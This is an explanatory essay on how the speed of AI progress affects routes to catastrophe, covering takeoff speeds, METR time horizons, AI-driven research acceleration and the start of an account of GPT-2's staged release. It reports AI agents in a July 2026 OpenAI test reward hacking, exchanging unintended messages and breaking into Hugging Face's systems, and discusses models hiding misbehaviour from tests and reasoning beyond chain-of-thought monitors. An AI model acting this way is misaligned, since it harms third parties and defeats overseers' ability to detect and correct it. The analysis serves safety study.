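# How the speed of AI progress affects each route to catastrophe

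## What speed means, and why it bears on every route

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that highly capable AI systems cause, or help people to cause, harm on the scale of a whole civilisation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three such outcomes: human extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people cannot recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future, which could happen while people remain alive and well off. Writers on the subject repeatedly describe five routes, or causal paths, from advanced AI to outcomes like these.

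- Loss of control: AI systems pursue ends that their developers did not intend, and nobody can correct them any longer.
- Cyber and biological misuse: people use AI to attack the computer systems that a society depends on, or to make and spread a pathogen. The AI does what its user wants, and the user wants harm.
- Seizure of power: a small group, such as a government or the leaders of an AI company, uses AI to take control of a state without the soldiers and officials whose cooperation earlier rulers needed.
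- War between states: AI upsets the military balance between rivals, or one of them attacks because it fears that the other is about to gain a lasting advantage.
- Gradual disempowerment: humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, without any sudden takeover.

Other lists divide the subject differently. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also worry about what rights digital minds should have, and Sienicki and Sienicki treat careless organisations and competition between developers as separate causes. But on all five routes the outcome depends on how capable AI is and how well people have prepared for AI of that capability. Speed matters because preparation may not keep up with capability.

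### Three speeds, and timelines

People who argue about the speed of AI often mean different things by it. One meaning is the current rate at which frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, are improving. A common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse put the doubling time of this horizon for machine-learning tasks at roughly seven months.

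Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. According to a summary by the research group AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a fast takeoff as lasting minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks a slow takeoff is more likely, based his definition on world output. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

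Even Christiano's slow takeoff would be much faster than current economic growth. World output now doubles about every 25 years, or grows a little under 3% a year, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Christiano's slow takeoff could therefore be over within a few years, and Bostrom would have called it moderate.

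According to the same essay, the dispute matters for safety because takeoff speed affects both how much warning people get and who controls the result. In a slow takeoff, people see the transformation coming, test systems slightly below human level and involve governments, but no single actor controls the result. In a fast takeoff, people get little warning, and whoever has the first human-level system controls what follows. A change in speed can therefore make one route to catastrophe less likely and another more likely. A slower takeoff gives people more time to keep control of AI, but it also leaves many competitors racing at once, which creates other dangers.

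Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first developer into general use. Falling prices drive much of it. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in late 2022, initially cost $20 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process), and MacAskill and Moorhouse report that less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. Regulation can slow diffusion without slowing research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano's opponent in the takeoff debate, used this point to object to defining takeoff by world output. Governments may keep self-driving cars off the roads for years, he argued, while laboratories keep working towards far more dangerous systems. World output would then look normal until very late. Christiano's test measures takeoff and diffusion together, which is a weakness if the aim is to know how much warning people will get.

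Timelines are different from speed. A timeline is an estimate of how long it will be until AI reaches some level of capability, and it leaves open how fast AI improves before or after that point. Somebody can expect human-level AI in thirty years and a takeoff of a week. The distinction matters in practice. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026), a paper on when to launch AI far beyond human ability, finds that under many assumptions the best course for people now alive is to reach artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as able as a person across the board) quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. On this view, whether AI should go slower depends on the stage of development.

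### The argument from response time

The central argument that speed raises risk has three premises.

1. On each route some human response holds the danger back. Examples are research into making AI do what its developers intend, software patches, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, constitutional checks and treaties.
2. Responses take time, because somebody has to notice the danger, agree on a remedy and put it into practice.
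3. The faster capability grows, the less of the response is ready when AI reaches any given level.

If all three hold, faster growth makes every route more dangerous, other things being equal. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, by Katja Grace and colleagues (2024), makes a similar case using the example of a car, whose stopping distance includes the distance it covers while the driver reacts. Perfect brakes are therefore not enough for a driver who has no time to react. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, used the same reasoning in July 2026 when it proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040 so that the world would be ready (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

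Critics reject different premises. Grace and colleagues list several objections to their own argument, and one is that deliberate steering may play no large role in whether a civilisation survives. Anyone who accepts this rejects the premise that responses hold the danger back, and will not much mind losing response time. Another objection is that AI will also speed up the detection of risks and the reaction to them, which challenges the premise that responses take time, or at least the assumption that they take as long as they used to.

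Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, reject the inference that faster growth means a weaker response. In their economic models, new technology brings remedies as well as dangers, and richer societies are willing to give up more for safety, so accelerating all technology together usually lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. But in one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while only the dangerous technology speeds up, and this can cut the probability of long-run survival to zero. The effect of acceleration therefore depends on whether responses speed up with the technology. A treaty that needs a ratification vote mostly would not, while patches written by AI systems may largely keep pace.

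Yudkowsky's picture of a fast takeoff undermines the premises for loss of control but leaves them in place for most other routes. If takeoff is fast, researchers must work out the theory for controlling such a system beforehand, without trial and error on weaker versions, and a deceptive AI may hide how capable it is. The response then cannot grow along with capability, so researchers have only the time before takeoff to prepare. Gradual disempowerment may instead happen too slowly to provoke a response, because people respond to what alarms them and a change that takes forty years may alarm nobody. In that case, slower progress would not bring more of a response.

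Bostrom can accept every premise and still oppose a long slowdown. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day and that a well-behaved superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths, so waiting could allow many preventable deaths even when it makes AI safer.

### How much changes during a response lag

The response lag is the time between the appearance of a dangerous capability and a working response to it. Suppose that some measured quantity, such as the time horizon, doubles every d months. During a lag of L months it doubles L/d times, so it grows by a factor of

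2^(L/d)

Suppose a law takes three years to go from the first alarm to enforcement, so that L is 36. With a doubling time of seven months, the quantity doubles a little more than five times and grows about 35-fold. With a doubling time of four months, it doubles nine times and grows 512-fold. If frontier models could do one-hour tasks when the lawmakers started, then by the time the law took effect they could do 35-hour tasks (most of a working week) at the slower pace and 512-hour tasks (about thirteen working weeks) at the faster one.

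The formula depends only on the ratio of L to d, so halving the lag has the same effect as doubling the doubling time. With a four-month doubling time, lawmakers would have to finish in under 21 months to keep the change to no more than 35-fold. The pace matters little for quick responses. In the month a software company takes to patch a flaw, the time horizon grows by about 10% at a seven-month doubling time and about 19% at a four-month one. If the premises above are right, slower growth helps laws and treaties most and patches least.

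The figure of 512 describes the length of tasks, and a model with a horizon 512 times longer is not 512 times as dangerous. Harm can depend on thresholds, so a lot of growth can change little before a small further increase changes a great deal. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15 yields an obscure journal paper, while the year it goes from 66 to 200 transforms society.

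Sienicki and Sienicki reject the simple formula "more capable AI, greater danger", because danger on the loss-of-control route also depends on how much autonomy and outside access a system has and on how good the safeguards are. They caution that the gap between AI capability and society's capacity to control it may widen and still leave an adequate margin, or stay constant and already be unsafe. The same caution applies to the arithmetic here, which also assumes a constant doubling time and leaves out abilities that the chosen measure misses. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that even demanding tests of machine-learning work use self-contained tasks with quick feedback, whereas real researchers choose between directions, coordinate with other teams and wait days for results.

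### A century in a decade

The arithmetic takes the lag as given, but the lag could shrink if everybody hurried. To explore how far, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask the reader to imagine that all the discoveries, inventions and political changes of 1925 to 2025 had happened in the decade after 1925. In that compressed history, about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

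Speed matters because people do not speed up along with technology. If everything sped up equally, including people's thoughts and conversations, history would run the same course in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the difference with a second version of their thought experiment, in which technology changes as much as it did between 1925 and 2025, over the same hundred years, but people are awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. Elections, court cases and parliamentary sessions would also keep much of their usual length.

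MacAskill and Moorhouse think that something like a century of technological progress in ten years will probably happen. They estimate that this would take about a 600-fold rise in total research effort, which they raise to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows about ten million-fold in the decade after it matches that of human researchers. The weakest step in their argument is from research effort to technology. They expect less acceleration in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, but argue that mathematics, computer science and simulation could make up for this in the average. That is reasonable for the average, but progress in mathematics doesn't speed up a response that needs a clinical trial.

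The thought experiment provides only limited evidence. It assumes that human decision-making stays slow, so it cannot show that institutions would fail to adapt, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI advisers might help significantly. The closest it comes to an observation is Robert F. Kennedy's remark that a decision about Cuba within 24 hours would probably have been different and riskier, which is one participant's judgement of one crisis. MacAskill and Moorhouse also say they are not arguing that accelerated progress would be worse than progress at the usual rate, only that it would bring problems of its own. The exercise does show that if technology speeds up tenfold and deliberation does not, people must make each decision with about a tenth of the thinking time. This supports the premise that responses take time, and the support is strongest for war and seizure of power, where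 the response often consists of human judgement and negotiation.

### State hazard and step hazard

The dangers discussed so far come from capability running ahead of the response, but some dangers come simply from waiting. Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether and when to have a risky operation. Every day without surgery carries a small chance of a fatal heart attack, and the chances add up. The operation carries a larger, one-time chance of death.

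The heart disease is a state hazard, a danger that builds up with every month spent at a given level of capability. The operation is a step hazard, a danger that comes with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. The EA Forum's reference entry *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to Bostrom's 2014 book. It gives asteroids as the standard example of a state hazard, because a collision is more likely by 2030 than by 2029, and names AI as perhaps the clearest case of a step hazard.

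Slowing down affects state hazard and step hazard differently. Suppose the untreated patient has a 1% chance of dying each month. The chance of dying is then 11% over a year of waiting and 21% over two. If the operation has a 10% death rate, that rate is the same whether it happens this year or next, and whether the surgeon works for two hours or four. Delay makes the operation safer only if something improves in the meantime, such as a better surgeon or a safer method becoming available. So slower AI progress adds to state hazard unless somebody uses the time to make the state safer, and it reduces step hazard only to the extent that somebody uses the time well.

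Few routes are purely a state hazard or purely a step hazard. Loss of control looks mostly like a step hazard, because each more capable generation of models is a new experiment. War between rivals in an arms race looks more like a state hazard, because every month of tension brings another chance of a fatal misjudgement. Misuse has features of both, because a new capability arrives in a step and attackers can then use it until there is a defence.

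People disagree about how the state hazard of the world before AI compares with the step hazard of AI itself. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of a chapter in Bostrom's book, reports that in 2014 he judged the state hazard to be low by comparison, which favours patience. It also reports Kenzi Amodei's objection that other dangers that come before AI may deserve more weight. The argument is that astronomers see no sign of other civilisations, so something may stop most of them before they spread through space. Runaway AI cannot be what stops them, because an AI that colonised the galaxy would be as visible as its makers. The objection is speculative, but if the world before AI is more dangerous than Bostrom judged, a slowdown has to improve safety more to be worthwhile.

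## Alignment research and capability growth, 2022 to 2026

Delay lowers a step hazard only if someone uses the time well. On the loss-of-control route, that is mainly the job of alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend and how to notice when they do not. Between 2022 and 2026, frontier models went from answering questions in a chat window to writing half of the new code at Google, according to a company figure cited in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). It is hard to judge whether alignment research kept up, because there are many measurements of capability and very few of safety.

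### What would count as keeping up

One test compares how much capability research and safety research have each sped up. If capability research now runs c times as fast as it used to and safety research s times as fast, the amount of safety work done per step of capability changes by a factor of s/c. That amount stays the same if both double their pace, but if capability research doubles its pace while safety research continues at its old one, each new generation of models gets half as much new safety work as earlier generations did.

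A steady ratio can still leave people worse off, because more capable models may need more safety work per step. Chan and colleagues define an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. The need rises when AI systems produce more code and experiments to check, or when a single decision about the next model has larger consequences. Chan and colleagues also distinguish the capacity for oversight from actual oversight, since a company can own a good monitoring tool and leave it switched off.

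Keeping up means that, for each generation of models, developers can notice and correct misbehaviour before it does irreversible harm. The ratio s/c helps predict whether they will still be able to do so.

### The capability record

The time horizon is the most widely quoted measure of capability, and METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, publishes it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time t. The curve can be written as

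P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The parameter h is the 50% horizon, because P is one half when t equals h, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting P to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h / 4^(1/b), which is always shorter. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

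Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the following METR values for later models, taken from the October 2026 data file, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

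Between the two Claude models, the 50% horizon grew about 2.4-fold in three months, while the 80% horizon grew only 1.4-fold. The later model could sometimes do much longer tasks but was not much more reliable on short ones. The intervals are wide, so the difference may be partly noise. If it is real, it matters which horizon is used. The 80% horizon is more relevant to whether work can be handed over without checking, while the 50% horizon, or one at a lower success rate still, is more relevant to the risk that one of a thousand copies of a model will succeed at something forbidden.

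The interval for Opus 4.6 also shows the measure failing. Its upper end is more than eleven times its lower end, because the method finds h by looking for tasks that a model fails about half the time, and METR had few long enough tasks. On 8 May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it posted a notice that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Five months later it had not added another model. Earlier revisions had been milder. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) re-estimated 14 of 33 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new values fell within the old intervals.

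Another problem with the horizon is METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without this assumption and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This mostly affects the older part of the record, since GPT-5 was already past two hours. Because models needed more improvement per doubling once they had passed 30 minutes, a constant doubling time would have hidden an acceleration.

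In November 2026, METR replaced the outdated tasks in its time-horizon measure with a set that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title also includes the claim that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The horizon on the old plot had been doubling every four months, compared with the roughly seven months METR first reported in March 2025, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on work that calls for judgement than on coding.

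Results from inside companies look less dramatic. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published by Ramez Naam in November 2026, compares the forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models completed grew far more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks made of tidy tasks that a program can mark. METR largely agrees with him about tidiness, and warns that a model with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do a professional's eight-hour day. They disagree about how much the trend in tidy tasks reveals about danger. Naam's data are better evidence on how much AI can do in an office, but weaker evidence on loss of control, because hacking has a clear test of success and tidy tasks measure it well.

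### AI doing AI research

Fairly regular growth in computing underlies these trends. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that each year hardware gets about 1.5 times cheaper for the same computation, spending on hardware rises 2.5-fold, and algorithms need about a third as much computing for the same result. Multiplied together, these give roughly tenfold annual growth in "effective compute". Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, could make growth faster than that.

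METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside attempt to find out whether this has begun. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked with the company's data from 12 August to 29 October. The main published evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmark scores into one scale. METR found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had gained on the AECI at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. From all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but that the true factor could be 1.3 or 3.

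METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, and attributed about 80% of it to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, with a lot of uncertainty. If the shares add, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one. Researchers told METR that AI was helping them far more than it was replacing them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who answered informal polls thought the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. Writing code faster also doesn't shorten the time experiments take to run.

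Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR has a record of disagreeing with the company. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. Having rejected weak survey evidence in the spring, METR was less likely to be misled by it in the autumn, but outsiders still cannot check the redacted material.

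The main objection to the 1.9 figure comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. As Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and large runs usually bring a one-off jump. With that jump accounted for, progress has been only about 1.4 times as fast. METR noted that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the test scores were only the part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic let it publish, not the main reason for its view. METR tried other statistical methods and benchmark sets, and nearly all gave a factor of about two.

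People who doubt that the gap is widening can also point to public models. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the acceleration is real and very dangerous, but he accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that there was a single step up at Mythos and that the rate was otherwise unchanged. The case for a steady acceleration depends on three newer models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic's gains also look smaller compared with rival companies' models than with its own earlier ones, so part of the speed-up may be Anthropic catching up.

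Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its research rose as it trained new models. In its August 2026 risk report, it judged that AI had not yet sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. It had promised stronger security and closer monitoring of its own development once it reached that threshold. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, its September model, gave a speed-up of 1.5 times or more, and the card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's November calculation, which included the unreleased models, was just under two. Soon afterwards, Rodriguez reports, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had crossed the threshold. Its evidence against a sustained doubling was reasonable when published and held for about two months. The company says it is still evaluating what crossing the threshold implies.

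So c is probably between 1.4 and 2 for well-specified tasks at one leading company. If safety research there has continued at its old pace, each step of capability now comes with 50% to about 70% as much safety work as before.

### What can be measured on the safety side

Nobody can estimate s with confidence. Chan and colleagues found that the existing data on automated AI research are mostly capability benchmarks, and that it is unclear even whether AI raises the productivity of safety teams as much as that of other teams. They recommend that companies start tracking measures such as the number of researchers, how researchers spend their time, how computing power is split between uses, and how many AI-made errors get past human reviewers. Outsiders could estimate headcount and computing power from public sources. METR's investigators saw Anthropic's figures for both, but the company redacted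 the detailed account of what it gave them.

The behaviour with the longest record in testing is reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well without doing the task. *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay from Anthropic's alignment team, describes how tests on partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 found reward hacking on coding tasks, and how adjustments to training reduced it but did not remove it. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that the problem was present in all current frontier language models, and that its own researchers had been describing it for a decade. Meanwhile the damage it can do has grown. Cheating on a coding test wastes some training, but the models that cheated in July 2026 broke into another company's servers.

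A falling rate of bad behaviour in tests would not prove that models are becoming safer either. Chan and colleagues point out that models sometimes try to hide misbehaviour, so the rate could fall because models get better at passing the tests. New tests also have no earlier results to compare with. OpenAI wrote its test for whether a model will attack the infrastructure around it only after the July incident, so the test can't show a trend until someone runs it on older models too.

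One safety measure can be checked against a forecast, and the result is bad. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a human or another AI can read this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intentions. That protects people only to the extent that a model needs to write in order to think. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that OpenAI's newest flagship, tested without written reasoning, probably had a 50% time horizon of 15 to 40 minutes, meaning that it completed about half of the tasks that take people that long. Astra came close to the top of the test, so the true figure could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour, but the UK AI Security Institute got 30 minutes on mathematics alone. An earlier paper by the same team, using data up to April 2026, had forecast 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

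If those numbers are right, Astra in 2026 is roughly where the team expected models to be in 2030. A model that can do half an hour of human work without writing anything down can also do that much planning without leaving a written trace. Nobody has shown that Astra does this, and its actions remain visible even when its reasoning is not. But *Putting up Bumpers* gave several reasons why a deceptive system would be caught, and one of them, that models would not do much more reasoning internally than the models of its day, is now weaker.

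### The Hugging Face incident as a matter of timing

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent here is a copy of a model that works through a task on its own, using tools. The agents were trying to score well on the test by finding the answers, and OpenAI had not meant them to reach the internet. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives enough dates to calculate the response lag.

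| Date (2026) | Event | Days before containment |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May | Agents in training begin leaving each other messages, which OpenAI never intended | 68 |
| About 26 May | An internal team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access | 55 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue | 23 |
| 5 July | A second alert, after which OpenAI shuts down the affected internal system | 15 |
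| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | 13 |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 9 to 7 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | 4 |
| 19 July | A third alert | 1 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and begins containment | 0 |

Hugging Face knew about the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attacker had touched OpenAI's data. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down the reported work involving that family of internal models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible and models derived from it. On 29 July it found one more copy running. OpenAI resumed work one workload at a time, under tighter restrictions. A month after the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*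 (2026), OpenAI was still holding back some model work and had delayed Astra, which it began to release in early September. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

The scale of the activity made it harder to follow. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's report on METR's investigation, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). A person reading one item a minute would need 29 working weeks to read them all. Having many agents also makes a success likely even when each agent's chance is low. If each of 700 agents had an independent 1% chance of finding a way in, there would be a 99.9% chance that at least one succeeded. These agents were not independent, because they shared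 what they learned, but sharing made them more dangerous.

Faster capability growth explains little of the delay. Over the 68 days between the first messages and containment, a horizon that doubles every four months grows by about 47%, and one that doubles every seven months by about 25%. Neither increase would have made a harmless model dangerous in that time. The failure was in how OpenAI handled information it already had. One team saw the messages in May and responders saw them in June, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp what the messages meant when they restarted the tests on 7 July.

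OpenAI also had tools that could have caught the agents. It later ran the automatic review system it uses on customer products over records of the incident and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. In tests with the settings of its public ChatGPT service, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by more than a factor of 100. OpenAI had deliberately left such protections off to measure the models' full capabilities. In the terms of Chan and colleagues, it had the capacity for oversight but did not use it. These are OpenAI's own tests, run after the event by people who knew what to look for, so they probably overstate how easily the company would have caught the agents at the time.

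A longer pause after the alert of 5 July might still have prevented the break-in. OpenAI spent two days on repairs, and the agents were inside Hugging Face four days after the tests restarted. Another week would have given somebody a chance to connect the alert with what the other team had seen in May. OpenAI's new rules seem to follow the same reasoning. According to CyberScoop, the company will alert staff within 30 minutes of a problem and pause the work automatically if nobody resolves it. The automatic pause is probably the more important change, since on 27 June people received an alert and decided to carry on.

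Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to examine the events of 7 to 13 July. The account of what staff saw and missed in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI alone.

### Would more time help?

The July incident suggests that time spent at a given level of capability is of little use without attention. Whether that time helps research is a separate question. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic and supports slowing the frontier, has listed what he would do with slower development. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* reproduces his list, which includes better interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), a stronger science of how AI behaviour develops, well-practised outside auditors, more powerful ways to restrain models, and thorough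 investigations of individual incidents.

How much a delay helps alignment research depends on how much of the work has to happen in sequence. Suppose a research programme would take a team 24 months, and 30% of it consists of steps that each wait for the result of the one before. With ten times the labour, human or AI, the other 70% shrinks from 16.8 months to 1.7, and the whole programme takes about nine months. Even with unlimited labour it takes 7.2 months. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If the models that the programme is meant to make safe arrive in six months, no amount of hiring finishes it in time, but with a three-month delay, ten times the labour is enough. If all the work could run in parallel, money would be a good substitute for time and the case for slowing down would be much weaker.

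Auditing is an example of sequential work. METR's investigation at Anthropic took eleven weeks, so one team working without a break could do fewer than five a year. Anthropic finished training two more models during those eleven weeks, according to dates in The Indian Express. Auditors who learn from each audit before starting the next would fall further behind each time the pace of AI progress doubled, and adding a second team would not give the first more experience.

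Samuel Hammond, who writes on AI policy, made a related argument in August 2026, in a passage Mowshowitz also reproduces. He said that when humans did all the research, their slowness left gaps between model releases in which researchers could probe new abilities and other people could adapt, and that automation removes those gaps unless somebody deliberately restores them. Hammond expects a jump that used to take three to six months to take a day once AI does all the research. That would be a speed-up of a hundredfold or more, whereas METR found a twofold one, so his forecast about full automation cannot be checked against present evidence. His point about the gaps still applies at a twofold speed-up, which would halve the time between releases.

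A delay can raise or lower the risk of missing a misaligned model, depending on how developers use it. *Putting up Bumpers* proposes that developers train a model, run many different tests for misalignment, and, if a test finds something, work out the cause and train again. According to the essay, each round also selects slightly for models that fool the tests. If every attempt produces a misaligned model and each test independently misses it 30% of the time, two tests let 9% of bad models through per round, and the chance that one gets through within ten rounds is 61%. With six tests, that chance is under 1%. Using a delay to run more rounds with the same two tests therefore raises the risk, while using it to build four new kinds of test greatly lowers it. The weak assumption is that the tests fail independently, since a model that knows it is being tested may fool all six in the same way.

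Yudkowsky's more basic objection is that alignment must succeed on the first critical attempt, the first time anyone runs a system able to defeat its makers. In his view, people can survive and learn from mistakes with weaker systems, but would not survive a mistake with that one. Lessons from weaker systems may not carry over, because testing a model that cannot escape does not show what it would do if it could. If he is right, extra time at the current level of capability helps only if it produces a theory good enough to trust without a test.

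Anthropic's essay agrees that a real science of alignment could take many years and will probably not arrive in time, and that its own method begins to fail once systems are substantially better than people at reasoning. It disagrees about what happens before that point. Its strategy is a bet that systems at about the level of a human expert will be detectable if misaligned, and that developers can then put those systems to work on the harder problem. The July incident partly supports each side. The agents left traces in May, June and early July, as the essay would predict, and the harm was limited and mostly reversible. But the misbehaviour went uncorrected for weeks after it was detected, even though the models involved were not trying to deceive anybody.

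The bet therefore depends on automated alignment research, with AI systems doing safety work as fast as they already do capability work. In the terms used earlier, s must rise as fast as c. Some safety work suits present models well. After the incident, OpenAI used its own models to look for weaknesses in its infrastructure, and used automated methods to search the records of millions of training and test runs for signs of misalignment. A person can confirm the findings in both cases. Other safety work consists of deciding what to look for, and there METR's November results are discouraging. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, a core task of safety research, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at assessing philosophical arguments, a skill needed to judge a theoretical case for safety.

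Chan and colleagues expected something like this before those results came out. Reinforcement learning, which is behind much of the recent progress, works best where a program can check the answer, and safety is harder to measure than capability. If that is the main obstacle, AI will keep speeding up capability research more than safety research until somebody finds a way to grade the parts that depend on judgement. Slower progress would then help mostly by giving people time to do those parts themselves. A few tasks in one evaluation are weak evidence, though, and models have improved quickly at things they were bad at a year earlier.

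The plan also requires people to check, at human speed, that the first automated researchers are trustworthy before anybody relies on them. *Putting up Bumpers* warns that a misaligned one could sabotage the research in ways that its users fail to notice. Developers may already have broken this order. By Anthropic's own count, Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish, under human supervision, by August 2026.

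## Iterative deployment: OpenAI's releases from GPT-2 to GPT-6

Alignment researchers can do only part of the work of preparing for more capable AI. Software companies have to patch flaws and legislators have to decide what to forbid, and most of them cannot start until they have some idea of what the next models can do. OpenAI tries to address this problem through iterative deployment, which means releasing AI in many small steps so that developers and society can learn from each one. Whether this works depends largely on how much time passes between releases.

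### GPT-2, released in four sizes

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any piece of text. The company was worried about misuse, so it published only the smallest of the four versions, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). According to MIT Technology Review, some researchers thought the precaution wise and others thought it a publicity stunt. OpenAI began calling this a "staged release" in May, when it published a version with 355 million parameters. It published a version with 774 million in August and the full one, with 1.5 billion, in November.

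OpenAI left gaps between the GPT-2 releases to study risks and benefits before the next size came out, as Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. Four outside research groups took part. Cornell University researchers asked people how credible they found GPT-2's writing, and the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. The small increase between the last two made OpenAI more inclined to release the largest. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda for four different ideologies. But OpenAI had found no strong evidence that anyone was misusing the model, and it released the largest version.

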